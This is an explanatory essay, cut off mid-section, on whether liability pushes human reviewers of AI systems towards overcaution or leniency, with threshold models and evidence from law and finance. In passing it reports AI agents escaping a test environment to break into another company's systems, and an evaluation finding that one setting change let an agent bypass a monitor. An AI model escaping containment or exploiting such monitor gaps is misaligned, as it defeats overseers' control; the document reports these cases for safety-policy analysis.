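# Does liability for errors make safety reviewers of AI systems overcautious?

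## Who reviews AI systems, and the two errors they can make

An AI safety reviewer is a person or organisation that decides whether an AI system can be released or used, and on what conditions. The term covers safety staff at AI developers, outside evaluators and auditors, certification bodies, and risk managers in firms that buy AI. Reviewers can err by approving a system that turns out to be dangerous, or by blocking or delaying one that was safe enough. Blame and legal liability mostly follow the first error, because someone has been harmed and there is a record of the approval.

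People disagree about whether this makes reviewers too cautious. Some argue that people held responsible for one kind of error will protect themselves by making more of the other kind. Others argue that reviewers start out too lenient, because the developers they examine often pay or employ them, and that the threat of liability only moves them closer to the right level of caution. Still others think the effect depends on the rule. A rule that punishes careless work may have different effects from one that punishes every bad outcome, and a rule could in principle punish needless refusals as well.

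### What each reviewer decides

The reviewers closest to a release work for the developer. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Under the April 2025 version of the company's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting this policy in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to employee use to public release.

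Reviewers in the Safety Advisory Group's position give advice, but the decision is made by someone who also has to consider revenue. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow the scope of a review, or to sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a different arrangement, in which one person can stop a release or a large training run, does not report to the chief executive, and cannot be dismissed by the laboratory alone.

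Outside evaluators test models and report what they find. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 could only send a model questions and read its answers, much as an ordinary customer can. A few have since gained more access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, sent a staff member to the AI company Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Evaluators can seldom block a release. Their influence comes from the report, because a developer that releases a model despite unfavourable findings may later have to explain why.

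Compliance auditors check only whether a system or company meets a stated rule. A bank might hire its usual audit firm to check that a credit-scoring model does not discriminate. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) classes such established firms, specialist start-ups and publicly accredited bodies as "gatekeepers", a term from finance for third parties whose approval others need or rely on. She notes that the start-ups have little reputation to lose yet, which matters because reputation is supposed to keep gatekeepers honest.

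Certifiers issue a formal finding that a product meets requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, certifiers are called "notified bodies" and are accredited by a public authority, though most developers are still allowed to assess themselves. Some American states have begun to recognise independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that an IVO's finding should hold only for a stated version of a system, in a stated use and under stated conditions. Clearing a model for drafting emails, for example, would not clear it for screening job applicants. This limit is good practice, and it also makes clear what the reviewer vouched for if something later goes wrong.

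Firms that use AI also review it. A hospital or an insurer has risk managers who decide whether to adopt a system and for which tasks. They can see how the system behaves with their own staff and customers. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, they rarely have the developer's information on how the model was built and tested, so they often decide without much of the evidence.

### The two errors

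Suppose that a system is either dangerous or safe enough, and that the reviewer either clears it or blocks it. The reviewer is correct to clear a safe system or block a dangerous one. Clearing a dangerous system is a false clearance, and blocking, delaying or condemning a safe one is a false alarm. In real reviews, danger comes in degrees and reviewers can clear a system on conditions, but this simple version is enough to state the problem.

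A case from medicine shows how a false clearance can expose a reviewer to lawsuits. The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had issued the certificates that PIP needed to sell them. As Langenbucher recounts, the scandal left thousands of victims, and a plaintiff argued that a look at PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. French courts held the certifier liable, but German courts did not. In both countries, victims could point to their injuries, the certificate, and a check that looked easy and obvious in hindsight.

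Now suppose the certifier had refused a sound implant from an honest manufacturer. The patients who would have done well with it would never have found out. A refusal also prevents anyone from gathering the evidence that could show it was wrong, because a product that nobody uses has no safety record.

The same is true of AI systems. OpenAI says that it is holding back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra while it works to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases. The delay may have averted a disaster or deprived people of a useful tool for some months, and an outsider cannot tell which. By contrast, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at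 OpenAI working out what the agents had done. It is hard to imagine a similar investigation into why a harmless model was released late.

The contrast has limits. Developers know what a late launch costs them, and an in-house reviewer will hear about it. If a competitor releases a similar model and it causes no harm, the false alarm may be discovered. Some false clearances also stay hidden for years. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants from one group slightly too often harms them, but no single applicant can see the pattern. Still, a reviewer will usually bear more of the consequences of a false clearance than of a false alarm, and the worry about overcaution rests on this asymmetry in blame.

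### Stricter reviewing and better reviewing

A reviewer can reduce false clearances by demanding more reassurance before clearing any system or by getting better at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. These two approaches have very different side effects.

In a hypothetical set of 100 AI systems, 10 are dangerous. The reviewer's tests sort the systems into three groups: 50 look good, with a 2% chance of danger each; 30 look doubtful, at 10%; and 20 look bad, at 30%. If those estimates are right, the groups contain 1, 3 and 6 dangerous systems. Which groups the reviewer clears depends on their clearance threshold, the highest probability of danger at which they will still clear a system.

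| Reviewer | Systems cleared | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 20%, ordinary tests | 80 | 4 | 14 |
| Threshold 5%, ordinary tests | 50 | 1 | 41 |
| Threshold 20%, better tests | 85 | 1 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% changes only the decisions on the thirty doubtful systems. The reviewer now blocks all thirty, of which 3 are dangerous and 27 are safe, so each false clearance avoided adds nine false alarms. Every threshold involves a trade-off between the two errors. A reviewer who clears everything makes 10 false clearances and no false alarms, while one who blocks everything makes 90 false alarms and no false clearances.

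Better tests sort the systems more accurately. Suppose that 85 systems now look good, of which 1 is dangerous, and 15 look bad, of which 9 are dangerous. At the old threshold of 20%, the reviewer makes 1 false clearance and 6 false alarms, fewer of each than before. The threshold also matters much less, since any value between 2% and 50% gives the same result.

METR's three weeks at Anthropic are an example of better testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor. An evaluator without access to the internal system could have missed this, however strict they were.

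The table alone is not enough to tell whether the reviewer with the 5% threshold is overcautious. A reviewer is overcautious if they block, delay or hedge more than would minimise the total expected harm from both errors, which depends on how bad each error is. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a false clearance does five, the total is 34 units at the 20% threshold (4 × 5 + 14) and 46 at the 5% threshold, so the stricter reviewer is overcautious. If a false clearance is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the totals are 94 and 61, and the stricter reviewer is right. A high refusal rate is therefore very weak evidence of overcaution without some estimate of the harm at stake, and for advanced AI such estimates vary enormously.

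The distinction also matters for liability, because a reviewer who fears a lawsuit may run more tests, or may run the same tests and refuse approval more often. More testing could make everyone better off if the tests are worth their cost, but more refusals may or may not.

### What a reviewer stands to lose

Liability takes several forms. A court can order a reviewer to pay damages, either to the client who hired them or to people the system harmed. The reviewer pays only if they were careless under a negligence rule, but pays however careful they were under strict liability. Regulators can impose fines, sometimes even when no one was harmed. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, which Brundage and colleagues mention in discussing aviation safety.

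A professional can also lose a licence, and an organisation its official designation, even for conduct that involves neither of the two errors. Kalkar and colleagues propose withdrawing designation from an IVO that mishandles a company's confidential information. Researchers can also get into trouble just for testing models, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that they risk legal threats or the loss of access. Some people have therefore called for a "safe harbour", which protects those who meet stated conditions. In the contractual version that Charnock and colleagues discuss, the developer promises not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

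Dismissal is quicker than any of these, and an employer may be able to impose it without going to court. Outside evaluators can similarly lose their next contract, and fear of that gives them a reason to clear a system. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, says evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

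A reviewer's liability is distinct from the developer's. When an AI product injures someone, the obvious defendant is the company that made it. Langenbucher explains that European product liability law, for example, applies to the makers of AI software but not to those who certify it. Victims may still have other claims against a certifier, and a developer may try to recover some of its losses from one. A huge judgment against a developer is therefore poor evidence that outside reviewers face much risk of liability. For in-house reviewers, who work for the developer, the risk depends on how much of the company's loss they personally bear.

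Reviewers often pay little of the money owed for their errors. An employer can offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the damages and legal costs that its staff incur in their work. Insurance moves the cost to an insurer in exchange for a premium. Both weaken the financial threat, though a premium that rises after each claim brings some of it back. Neither protects a reviewer from losing a licence or going to prison. Personal liability, meaning legal or professional sanctions that fall on the individual and not on the employer, may therefore affect behaviour far more than a larger sum that the firm pays. Langenbucher reports the related concern that holding a firm liable may do too little to deter the individuals inside it.

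Insurance cover is also patchy. The AI Act requires most notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but Langenbucher thinks this more likely protects the developer who hired them than injured third parties. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. An established audit firm can absorb a claim without insurance, but a consultancy of one or two people may be put out of business by it. Such a consultancy may also be judgment-proof, meaning it has so few assets that the size of the claim hardly matters to it.

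### Overcaution without a refusal

Counting blocked systems would miss much of the overcaution, because a nervous reviewer has many options short of blocking a system, and several of them look like diligence.

The simplest form of overcaution is delay. A reviewer can keep asking for more tests after the results have stopped changing anyone's mind. A reviewer can also demand extra controls. Langenbucher traces an argument through the literature on financial auditors that fear of liability can lead auditors to recommend more spending on compliance than it is worth.

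A reviewer can also hedge the report until it commits them to nothing. Hedging is sometimes honest. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a developer cannot game a review by withholding information. But a reviewer who has plenty of evidence and doesn't want to commit to a conclusion can report the same finding, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

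Reviewers can also narrow a review to what they can defend, leaving no one responsible for the awkward questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that legal risk may lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. Neither response makes the public safer, because dangers outside the scope go unexamined and softened warnings make release easier. Reviewers who are cautious to protect themselves can therefore produce false clearances. They are making a defensive decision, which means choosing an option they think is worse for the organisation or the public because it protects them.

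Passing the decision upward is harder to judge. Senior people may have information and authority that the reviewer lacks, and serious concerns ought to reach them. But a reviewer who sends every routine case to the board adds little except delay. The escalation path in *Who Can Say No?* runs from a senior person in the laboratory to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step that at least prevents a case from being held up indefinitely.

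Finally, a reviewer can avoid being wrong about a risky system by declining to review it. The developer may then go to a less careful reviewer or release the system with no outside review.

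## The argument that liability makes reviewers overcautious

People who think that liability makes reviewers overcautious usually assume that reviewers are competent and want to serve the public, but are penalized for approving a harmful system and hardly at all for blocking a beneficial one. They argue that such reviewers will block some systems that society would be better off having, even after estimating the danger correctly. The core of the argument is a short piece of algebra. Psychologists and economists have added reasons to think that the imbalance is large in practice and that it distorts reviewers' reports as well as their decisions.

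### Where the threshold should be

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, H the cost to society of a false clearance, and B the cost to society of a false alarm. Clearing the system costs society pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Clearing is therefore the better choice when pH is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

p < B/(B + H)

If a false alarm does 10 units of harm and a false clearance does 90, a reviewer should raise an alarm when the probability that the system is unsafe exceeds 10/100, or 10%. The threshold is about 17% if a false clearance is only five times as bad as a false alarm, and just under 5% if it is twenty times as bad.

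But the reviewer does not pay these costs in full. Suppose that a false clearance costs the reviewer a share a of H, through damages, fines, lost work or disgrace, and that a false alarm costs the reviewer a share b of B, perhaps through a developer's complaints. A reviewer who looks only at their own losses clears a system when:

p < bB/(bB + aH)

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.005, the reviewer loses 4.5 units from a false clearance and 0.05 from a false alarm. Their threshold is 0.05/4.55, or about 1.1%. They therefore block every system with a 1.1% to 10% chance of being unsafe, even though society would want them to clear it.

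If a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, society loses an average of 4.5 units if the reviewer clears it (5% of 90) and 9.5 if the reviewer blocks it (95% of 10). The reviewer loses an average of 0.225 units by clearing it and less than 0.05 by blocking it. The reviewer therefore blocks it, which leaves society 5 units worse off on average than clearing it would.

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out and the threshold returns to 10%. This is true whether the reviewer bears half of each cost or a thousandth of each. The argument is therefore about lopsided liability, and heavy liability is not a problem in itself. (A reviewer who bears only a thousandth of each cost has little reason to pay for good tests, but that is a different problem.) With H at 90 and B at 10, the threshold depends on the ratio of the two shares as follows:

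| Reviewer's share of H divided by share of B | Reviewer's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.2% |

The harm from a low threshold depends on how many systems fall in the gap. In the earlier set of 100 systems, even the fifty that looked good each had a 2% chance of being dangerous, so a reviewer with a threshold of 1.1% would block all 100. Blocking those fifty would lose 490 units, because 49 of them are safe, while clearing them would lose 90.

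The reviewer in the algebra is selfish, but most people are not entirely selfish. Suppose that the reviewer also feels a tenth of society's loss from either error, on top of their own losses. A false clearance is now a loss of 13.5 units to them and a false alarm a loss of 1.05, so the threshold rises from 1.1% to 7.2%. This fairly modest concern for the public removes most of the distortion. The distortion can be large in practice only if reviewers care little about the public or if their personal stakes in the two errors are very uneven.

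### Hindsight

A negligence rule should prevent overcaution, because it holds reviewers liable only when they fail to take reasonable care. American courts often define reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand: a defendant should have taken a precaution if it cost less than the harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this standard, a reviewer who clears a system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, when the right threshold is 10%, has acted reasonably and should owe nothing even if the disaster happens. The argument therefore has to explain why careful reviewers would still expect to pay damages. One possible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable once it has happened.

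Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects judgments about precautions. They gave 76 Stanford undergraduates an invented case about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the bridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the researchers told participants to favour the precaution only if they put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided. The rest heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The same actors played the witnesses in both versions and gave almost identical testimony.

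Of the 25 participants at the planning hearing, who did not know about the flood, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, who did know about it, 29 (57%) held the city liable for not having hired one. The judge warned roughly half of the trial participants about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning had no measurable effect. Of those who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not.

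This was a small study of students who decided alone, without a jury's discussion or instructions on the burden of proof. People may also be readier to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge these limits, but point out that a defendant faces a trial either way. Among participants who reached the same verdict, those who knew about the flood gave almost the same probabilities as those who did not, so some may have settled on blame first and picked a figure to match. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates two errors that could both be at work here, either of which would hurt a reviewer in court. In the paper, "hindsight bias" means seeing a bad outcome as more predictable than it was, and "outcome bias" means assuming that whoever caused an accident was careless.

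Other experiments had similar results. The Jury Expert, a publication on trials and juries, describes a 1999 study by Hastie and colleagues about a railroad that had been ordered to stop running. Of the participants who learned that a train had later crashed and spilled toxins, 67% called the company negligent for continuing to operate. Of those asked to judge without knowing of a crash, only 33% would have stopped the railroad from running. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports hindsight bias among judges who assessed a criminal case, though earlier evidence on professional judges was thin and inconsistent.

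Hindsight raises the share of H that a reasonable reviewer can expect to pay. Suppose a court would wrongly judge a reasonable clearance careless half of the time, and a reviewer found careless pays a tenth of H. The reviewer's expected share is then 5%, the figure in the worked example, even though the law is meant to punish only carelessness. Hindsight has no matching effect on false alarms, because they seldom come to light.

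These experiments measured how people judge a decision after the fact, but did not test whether decision-makers anticipate those judgments and act differently. Kamin and Rachlinski predict from theory that they will, by spending more on precautions than the costs and benefits justify. The precaution in their case was an extra safeguard, which is closer to ordering more tests than to refusing to approve a system.

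### Avoiding complaints

Reviewers can also become biased without any threat of a lawsuit. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2007) models a public official who wants to make good decisions but also wants a good reputation with her peers and future employers. She regulates an electricity company and can be tough, by opening a review to cut its revenue, or generous, by leaving it alone. She should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high, but only the company knows its costs for certain. The official has a clue about them, and abler officials get more reliable clues.

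The company announces that it will publicise the official's mistakes when she has been tough and say nothing when she has been generous. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that able officials judge the costs correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that outsiders start by giving any official a 50% chance of being able. If both types act on their evidence, a tough decision that proves right raises that chance to 60%, and one that proves wrong lowers it to 20%. Outsiders learn nothing from a generous decision, so the chance stays at 50%. An able official with evidence of low costs can expect it to average 56% if she is tough. A less able one with the same evidence can expect 44%, which is below the 50% she would keep by being generous, so generosity is safer for her reputation.

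If the less able official cares enough about her reputation, she will sometimes be generous when her own evidence favours toughness. She will not do so every time, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and she would want to be tough too. Able officials still follow the evidence. The bias is therefore partial and limited to less able officials, and it grows as they care more about their reputations.

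The same argument can be made about safety reviewers. People usually complain more loudly when a reviewer clears an unsafe system than when a reviewer rejects a safe one, so a reviewer who wants to avoid complaints has a reason to refuse clearance. Overcaution would then be worst among reviewers who doubt their own judgement, and AI evaluation probably has many of them because the field is so new.

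But the direction of the bias depends on who can complain. In Leaver's model the regulated company can, so the official becomes too lenient. Her evidence, from American state utility commissions, also concerns leniency. She reasoned that commissioners with longer terms worry less about their next job, so they should be readier to open reviews when costs are falling. If companies were winning commissioners over with bribes or favours, longer terms should make commissioners more lenient, because there would be more time to build trust. The data fitted the first prediction. Where operating costs were lowest, the yearly chance of a review was about 12 percentage points higher with a six-year term than with a five-year one. Where costs were highest, there was no difference. An extra year was also associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. The version in the *American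 Economic Review*, Leaver (2009), reaches the same conclusion about the two theories.

Leaver offers good evidence that officials avoid complaints, but in her data this made them too lenient towards industry. Like the electricity company, an AI developer is well informed, can afford publicity, and knows better than anyone when a refusal was a mistake. An AI reviewer would lean towards refusal or approval depending on whether accident victims or developers can cause more trouble. Leaver also finds no bias when mistakes of both kinds are revealed, which is close to the result for equal shares.

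### Warnings that lose their meaning

A nervous reviewer can also do harm by reporting too much. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, studies banks, which must report transactions that look like money laundering to the American government. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts treats the banks as "honest informants" who have no wish to help criminals, and shows how large fines can still make their reports useless.

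The reasoning depends on the model's assumption that the government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how suspicious the bank found the transaction. The bank is never certain that a transaction is innocent, so not filing always risks a fine. It files whenever the expected fine for not filing is greater than the cost of filing.

In an invented set of 1,000 transactions, 10 are laundering. The bank's checks flag 9 of the 10, along with 99 innocent transactions. If the bank reports only the 108 it flagged, one report in twelve leads to a real case. One of the other 892 transactions is laundering. If filing a report costs $100 and investigators would uncover half of any laundering the bank failed to report, reporting a flagged transaction is worth the cost once the fine exceeds $2,400. For an unflagged transaction, the fine has to exceed about $178,000. Between these figures, the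 bank reports only flagged transactions, provided the fine is also high enough to justify the cost of the checks. Above the higher figure, it reports everything, and only one report in a hundred leads to a real case, the same rate as picking transactions at random.

Raising fines from zero therefore helps at first, because without them a bank would not bother to check. But past a certain point, higher fines make banks' reports uninformative. In Takáts's model, very high fines are worse than none, because the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would if banks reported nothing, and society still pays for the checking and paperwork.

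Takáts finds the same pattern in American data. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Yearly filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. The agency worried that banks had come to see more filing as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny". This evidence is suggestive, but a few national trends cannot isolate the effect of fines from the many other changes in American law enforcement after the attacks of September 2001.

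Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues later called the problem a "crucial shortcoming" that any system against money laundering has to address. Evidence from Italy is more reassuring. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Pressure on banks can evidently produce useful reports as well as defensive ones. This fits the rising part of Takáts's curve but does not rule out the falling part at higher penalties.

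Takáts proposes lower fines, a period free of fines for banks with good reporting records, and a fee for each report. The fee is the most interesting proposal because it makes the bank bear more of the cost of a false alarm, when its share had been close to zero. He also concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. A government that cares more about a crime investigates it more, so failing to report is already riskier for the bank and a smaller fine has the same effect.

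The model fits some AI reviews better than others. If an evaluator attaches a grave warning to every AI system, a regulator cannot tell which warnings to act on. But a safety report can explain how worried the evaluator is and why, so it is less prone to this problem than a bank's yes-or-no filing, unless its readers look only at the verdict. A reviewer's warning may also stop a release, whereas a bank's report usually leaves the customer free to go on banking.

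### Who applies the argument to AI

Brundage and colleagues come closest to applying this argument to AI reviewers. They favour much more auditing, which makes them unlikely critics of liability. But they worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, could face claims far larger than their fees and so may "rationally decline engagements involving the highest-risk systems", where an independent opinion is most valuable.

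Suppose an auditor charges $300,000 and sees a 1% chance of a $50 million claim. The expected loss is $500,000, so it makes sense to turn the work down however good the tests are. But a firm with only $2 million in assets is largely judgment-proof, and its expected loss is just $20,000. Its owners might still refuse to risk the whole business on one client, but the financial case for refusing is much less clear than the size of the claim suggests.

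Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that sues because an honest but critical audit hurt its share price. Liability of this sort discourages auditors from blocking or criticising a system, and could make them too lenient. They recommend a safe harbour that covers good-faith work, applies only to auditors who follow established good practice, and never frees both the developer and the auditor of responsibility for the same harm. When the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, asked for comments on AI accountability, a number of commenters wanted protection for researchers who evaluate AI in good faith, and perhaps for some auditors, according to the agency's *Liability Rules and Standards*. Some doubted that companies should get a safe harbour for harms that their AI systems cause.

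Langenbucher draws on an older debate about financial auditors. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class", and critics of strict liability still worry about claims that no insurer would cover. They also object that an auditor who cannot tell honest clients from fraudulent ones has to charge both for the average risk, which may drive honest clients away. If the same happened in AI, careful developers would pay for the risks that careless ones take. Langenbucher concludes that strict liability is a poor fit for AI gatekeepers, but she wants them to face accreditation and independence requirements.

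The argument also appears in debates about companies that use AI. Daniel Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to state laws that impose special liability on AI-assisted decisions in fields such as hiring and lending. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) writes that "litigation risk makes companies hesitant to deploy AI technology", even where it would make decisions fairer. If a bank's risk managers reject a lending system that would have been less biased than its staff, the false alarm harms the applicants the staff continue to turn down. But Lyons gives no measurements of how many useful systems companies have rejected, or of how biased those systems would have been.

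### What a reviewer gains by clearing a system

The strongest objection is that the argument leaves out what a reviewer gains by clearing a system, such as another contract or an employer's goodwill. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest.

The formula can accommodate this. If clearing a system brings the reviewer a gain g whatever happens afterwards, the threshold becomes:

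(bB + g)/(bB + aH)

In the worked example, a gain from approval of only 0.4 units, less than a tenth of the 4.5 units the reviewer would lose from a false clearance, brings the threshold back from 1.1% to about 10%. A gain of 1 unit raises it to 23%, which makes the reviewer far too lenient despite the liability. Without any liability for false clearances, a reviewer with even a small gain from approval would clear everything. Uneven blame therefore does not by itself show that reviewers are overcautious, because it may only offset the gain from approval.

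The same objection applies to Takáts's model because it sets the bank's earnings from each transaction to zero. He accepts that banks and auditors are reluctant to pass on bad news about their clients, but his model leaves out the profit from keeping a customer happy.

One reply is that many reviewers gain little by approving. Leaver notes that American law largely prevents regulators from moving to jobs in the industry they regulated, and her data are evidence against the theory that companies buy favourable decisions. Salaried officials also have no fee to lose by refusing approval. This reply works for public agencies and perhaps for some certifiers, but much less well for auditors hired by the developer.

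Brundage and colleagues' point about fees suggests a better reply for private auditors. A fee pays for the work and need not grow with the damage a system could do, but a claim for damages can. Suppose the losses from both errors grow a hundredfold, to 1,000 units for a false alarm and 9,000 for a false clearance. The right threshold is still 10%, but if the reviewer's gain from approval stays at 0.4 units, their own threshold falls back to about 1.2%. On this view, payment may make reviewers too lenient about ordinary products, while liability may make them too cautious about the most powerful systems. The reply fails if the reviewer's gain also grows with the stakes, as it might for an auditor who depends on one large developer and would lose every future contract by blocking that developer's most important release.

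## The argument that reviewers are too lenient and liability corrects them

The company that builds an AI system usually chooses its reviewers, pays them and decides how much of the system they can see, so a reviewer who blocks a release may not be asked to review another. Critics of this arrangement think reviewers mostly err by approving too much. In their view, liability gives reviewers a reason to stand up to their clients, and removing it would make reviewers even more lenient.

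### Pressure from developers

Some evaluators have told Bauer-Kahan, the California assembly member, that they have to be careful, and she asks on Jefferson Public Radio what they leave unsaid to keep their access and contracts. This evidence is second-hand, and she names no evaluator and no system that one wrongly cleared. A "careful" evaluator may simply word criticism politely. But the evaluators had little reason to exaggerate, since the admission makes their own reports less credible.

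Developers can influence even evaluators who take no fee, because they control access. METR, for example, could work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic let it. A charity that publishes a harsh report might keep all its funding and still lose the chance to do this kind of work.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares AI evaluation to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid agencies to rate how safe their bonds were and could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, so a strict agency risked losing the fee to a more lenient one. Investors could at least compare ratings with later defaults. AI evaluations are harder to check because, as Langenbucher notes, auditors rarely publish their methods or results and agreed testing standards hardly exist yet.

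### How much liability would offset the pressure

The threshold model can show how strong the pressure has to be. Suppose that blocking a system costs the reviewer F in lost business, such as next year's contract. For an in-house reviewer, F might be a promotion. It takes the place of the gain g in the earlier formula, since a reviewer who would lose F by blocking is better off by F if they clear. They therefore clear a system when:

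p < (bB + F)/(bB + aH)

In the earlier example, a false clearance caused a loss of 90 units to society and 4.5 to the reviewer, while a false alarm caused a loss of 10 to society and 0.05 to the reviewer. If F is 2, the reviewer's threshold is 2.05/4.55, or about 45%, but the right threshold is still 10%.

The reviewer is this lenient even though a false clearance would cost them more than twice as much as the lost business. This is because they are certain to lose the business if they block the system, but pay for clearing it only if it turns out to be dangerous. If a system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, society loses an average of 27 units if the reviewer clears it and 7 if they block it. The reviewer loses an average of 1.35 units by clearing it and just over 2 by blocking it, so they clear it.

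As before, a reviewer with no liability clears everything, including systems they know to be dangerous.

To bring the threshold back to 10%, the reviewer's share of H has to satisfy:

2.05/(0.05 + 90a) = 0.1

The denominator must therefore equal 20.5, so 90a is 20.45 and a is about 0.23. The reviewer would have to bear about 23% of the harm from a false clearance, more than four times the original 5%.

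| Reviewer's share of H, when F is 2 | Reviewer's threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | Clears everything |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 23% | 10% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 2.3% |

The last two rows show that liability can overcorrect. A reviewer who had to pay for all the harm would be far too cautious, despite the pressure from clients, because they would still bear almost none of the loss from a false alarm. The argument supports only enough liability to offset the lost business, unless something else also makes reviewers lenient.

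Another remedy is to reduce F. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have also signed a letter urging developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff, which would make it harder for a developer to punish one group for a bad report. In the example, cutting F from 2 to 0.4 restores the 10% threshold with no change in liability. But cutting F to zero lowers the threshold to 1.1%, which makes the reviewer overcautious again. Anyone who makes reviewers independent of their clients would therefore need to reconsider how much liability reviewers bear.

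### Gatekeeper liability

Lawyers have long debated whether to hold people responsible for wrongdoing that they neither commit nor chiefly profit from. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined the case for penalising private parties who could stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve a fraudulent client's books. Kraakman called this "gatekeeper liability" and treated it as a supplement to punishing the wrongdoers.

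Reviewer liability is attractive because a gatekeeper usually has less to gain than its client, so a smaller penalty can deter it. Suppose a developer expects to make 30 units from a release, mostly by taking customers from rivals, so that society would lose only 10 if the reviewer blocked a safe system. If the system has a 30% chance of being dangerous and the expected harm is 27 units, the developer would release it even if it had to pay for all the harm. The reviewer loses only 2 units of business by refusing, so it will refuse if clearing a dangerous system would cost it about 7 units or more.

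Liability corrects leniency only if the reviewer can detect the danger and refusing approval affects the developer. Langenbucher points out that a firm can do without a reviewer where the law does not require an outside review. Liability may then make reviewers stricter but also lead developers to stop hiring them. The argument is stronger for certifiers whose approval a developer needs to sell a product.

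Some scholars think that reputation already keeps gatekeepers honest, because an auditor with many clients should not risk its good name for one fee. Langenbucher notes that this can fail if outsiders never learn of the auditor's mistakes, if one client pays most of the fees, or if the auditor wants to sell the same client consulting services. A partner may also depend on a client who matters little to the firm, although Langenbucher cites Kraakman's view that large firms are harder to corrupt because their partners share income and liability.

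She thinks new AI auditing firms may become "rationally captured", giving overly favourable certificates to win clients because they don't yet have a reputation to protect. Established firms have a reputation to lose, but they also have more consulting work to sell.

Liability to injured third parties adds a threat that the client cannot bargain away. A developer who wanted a lenient review is unlikely to sue the reviewer for providing one, but the people harmed might. The threat is weak if the reviewer is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the damages. If one unit in the example is a million dollars, a consultancy with $2 million in assets can lose at most $2 million by clearing a dangerous system. It loses the same amount in business by blocking one, so it will clear everything, whatever damages a court might order. To address this, defenders of outside review have proposed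 either threatening the reviewer's licence or giving the job to someone with more money.

### Licensed private verifiers

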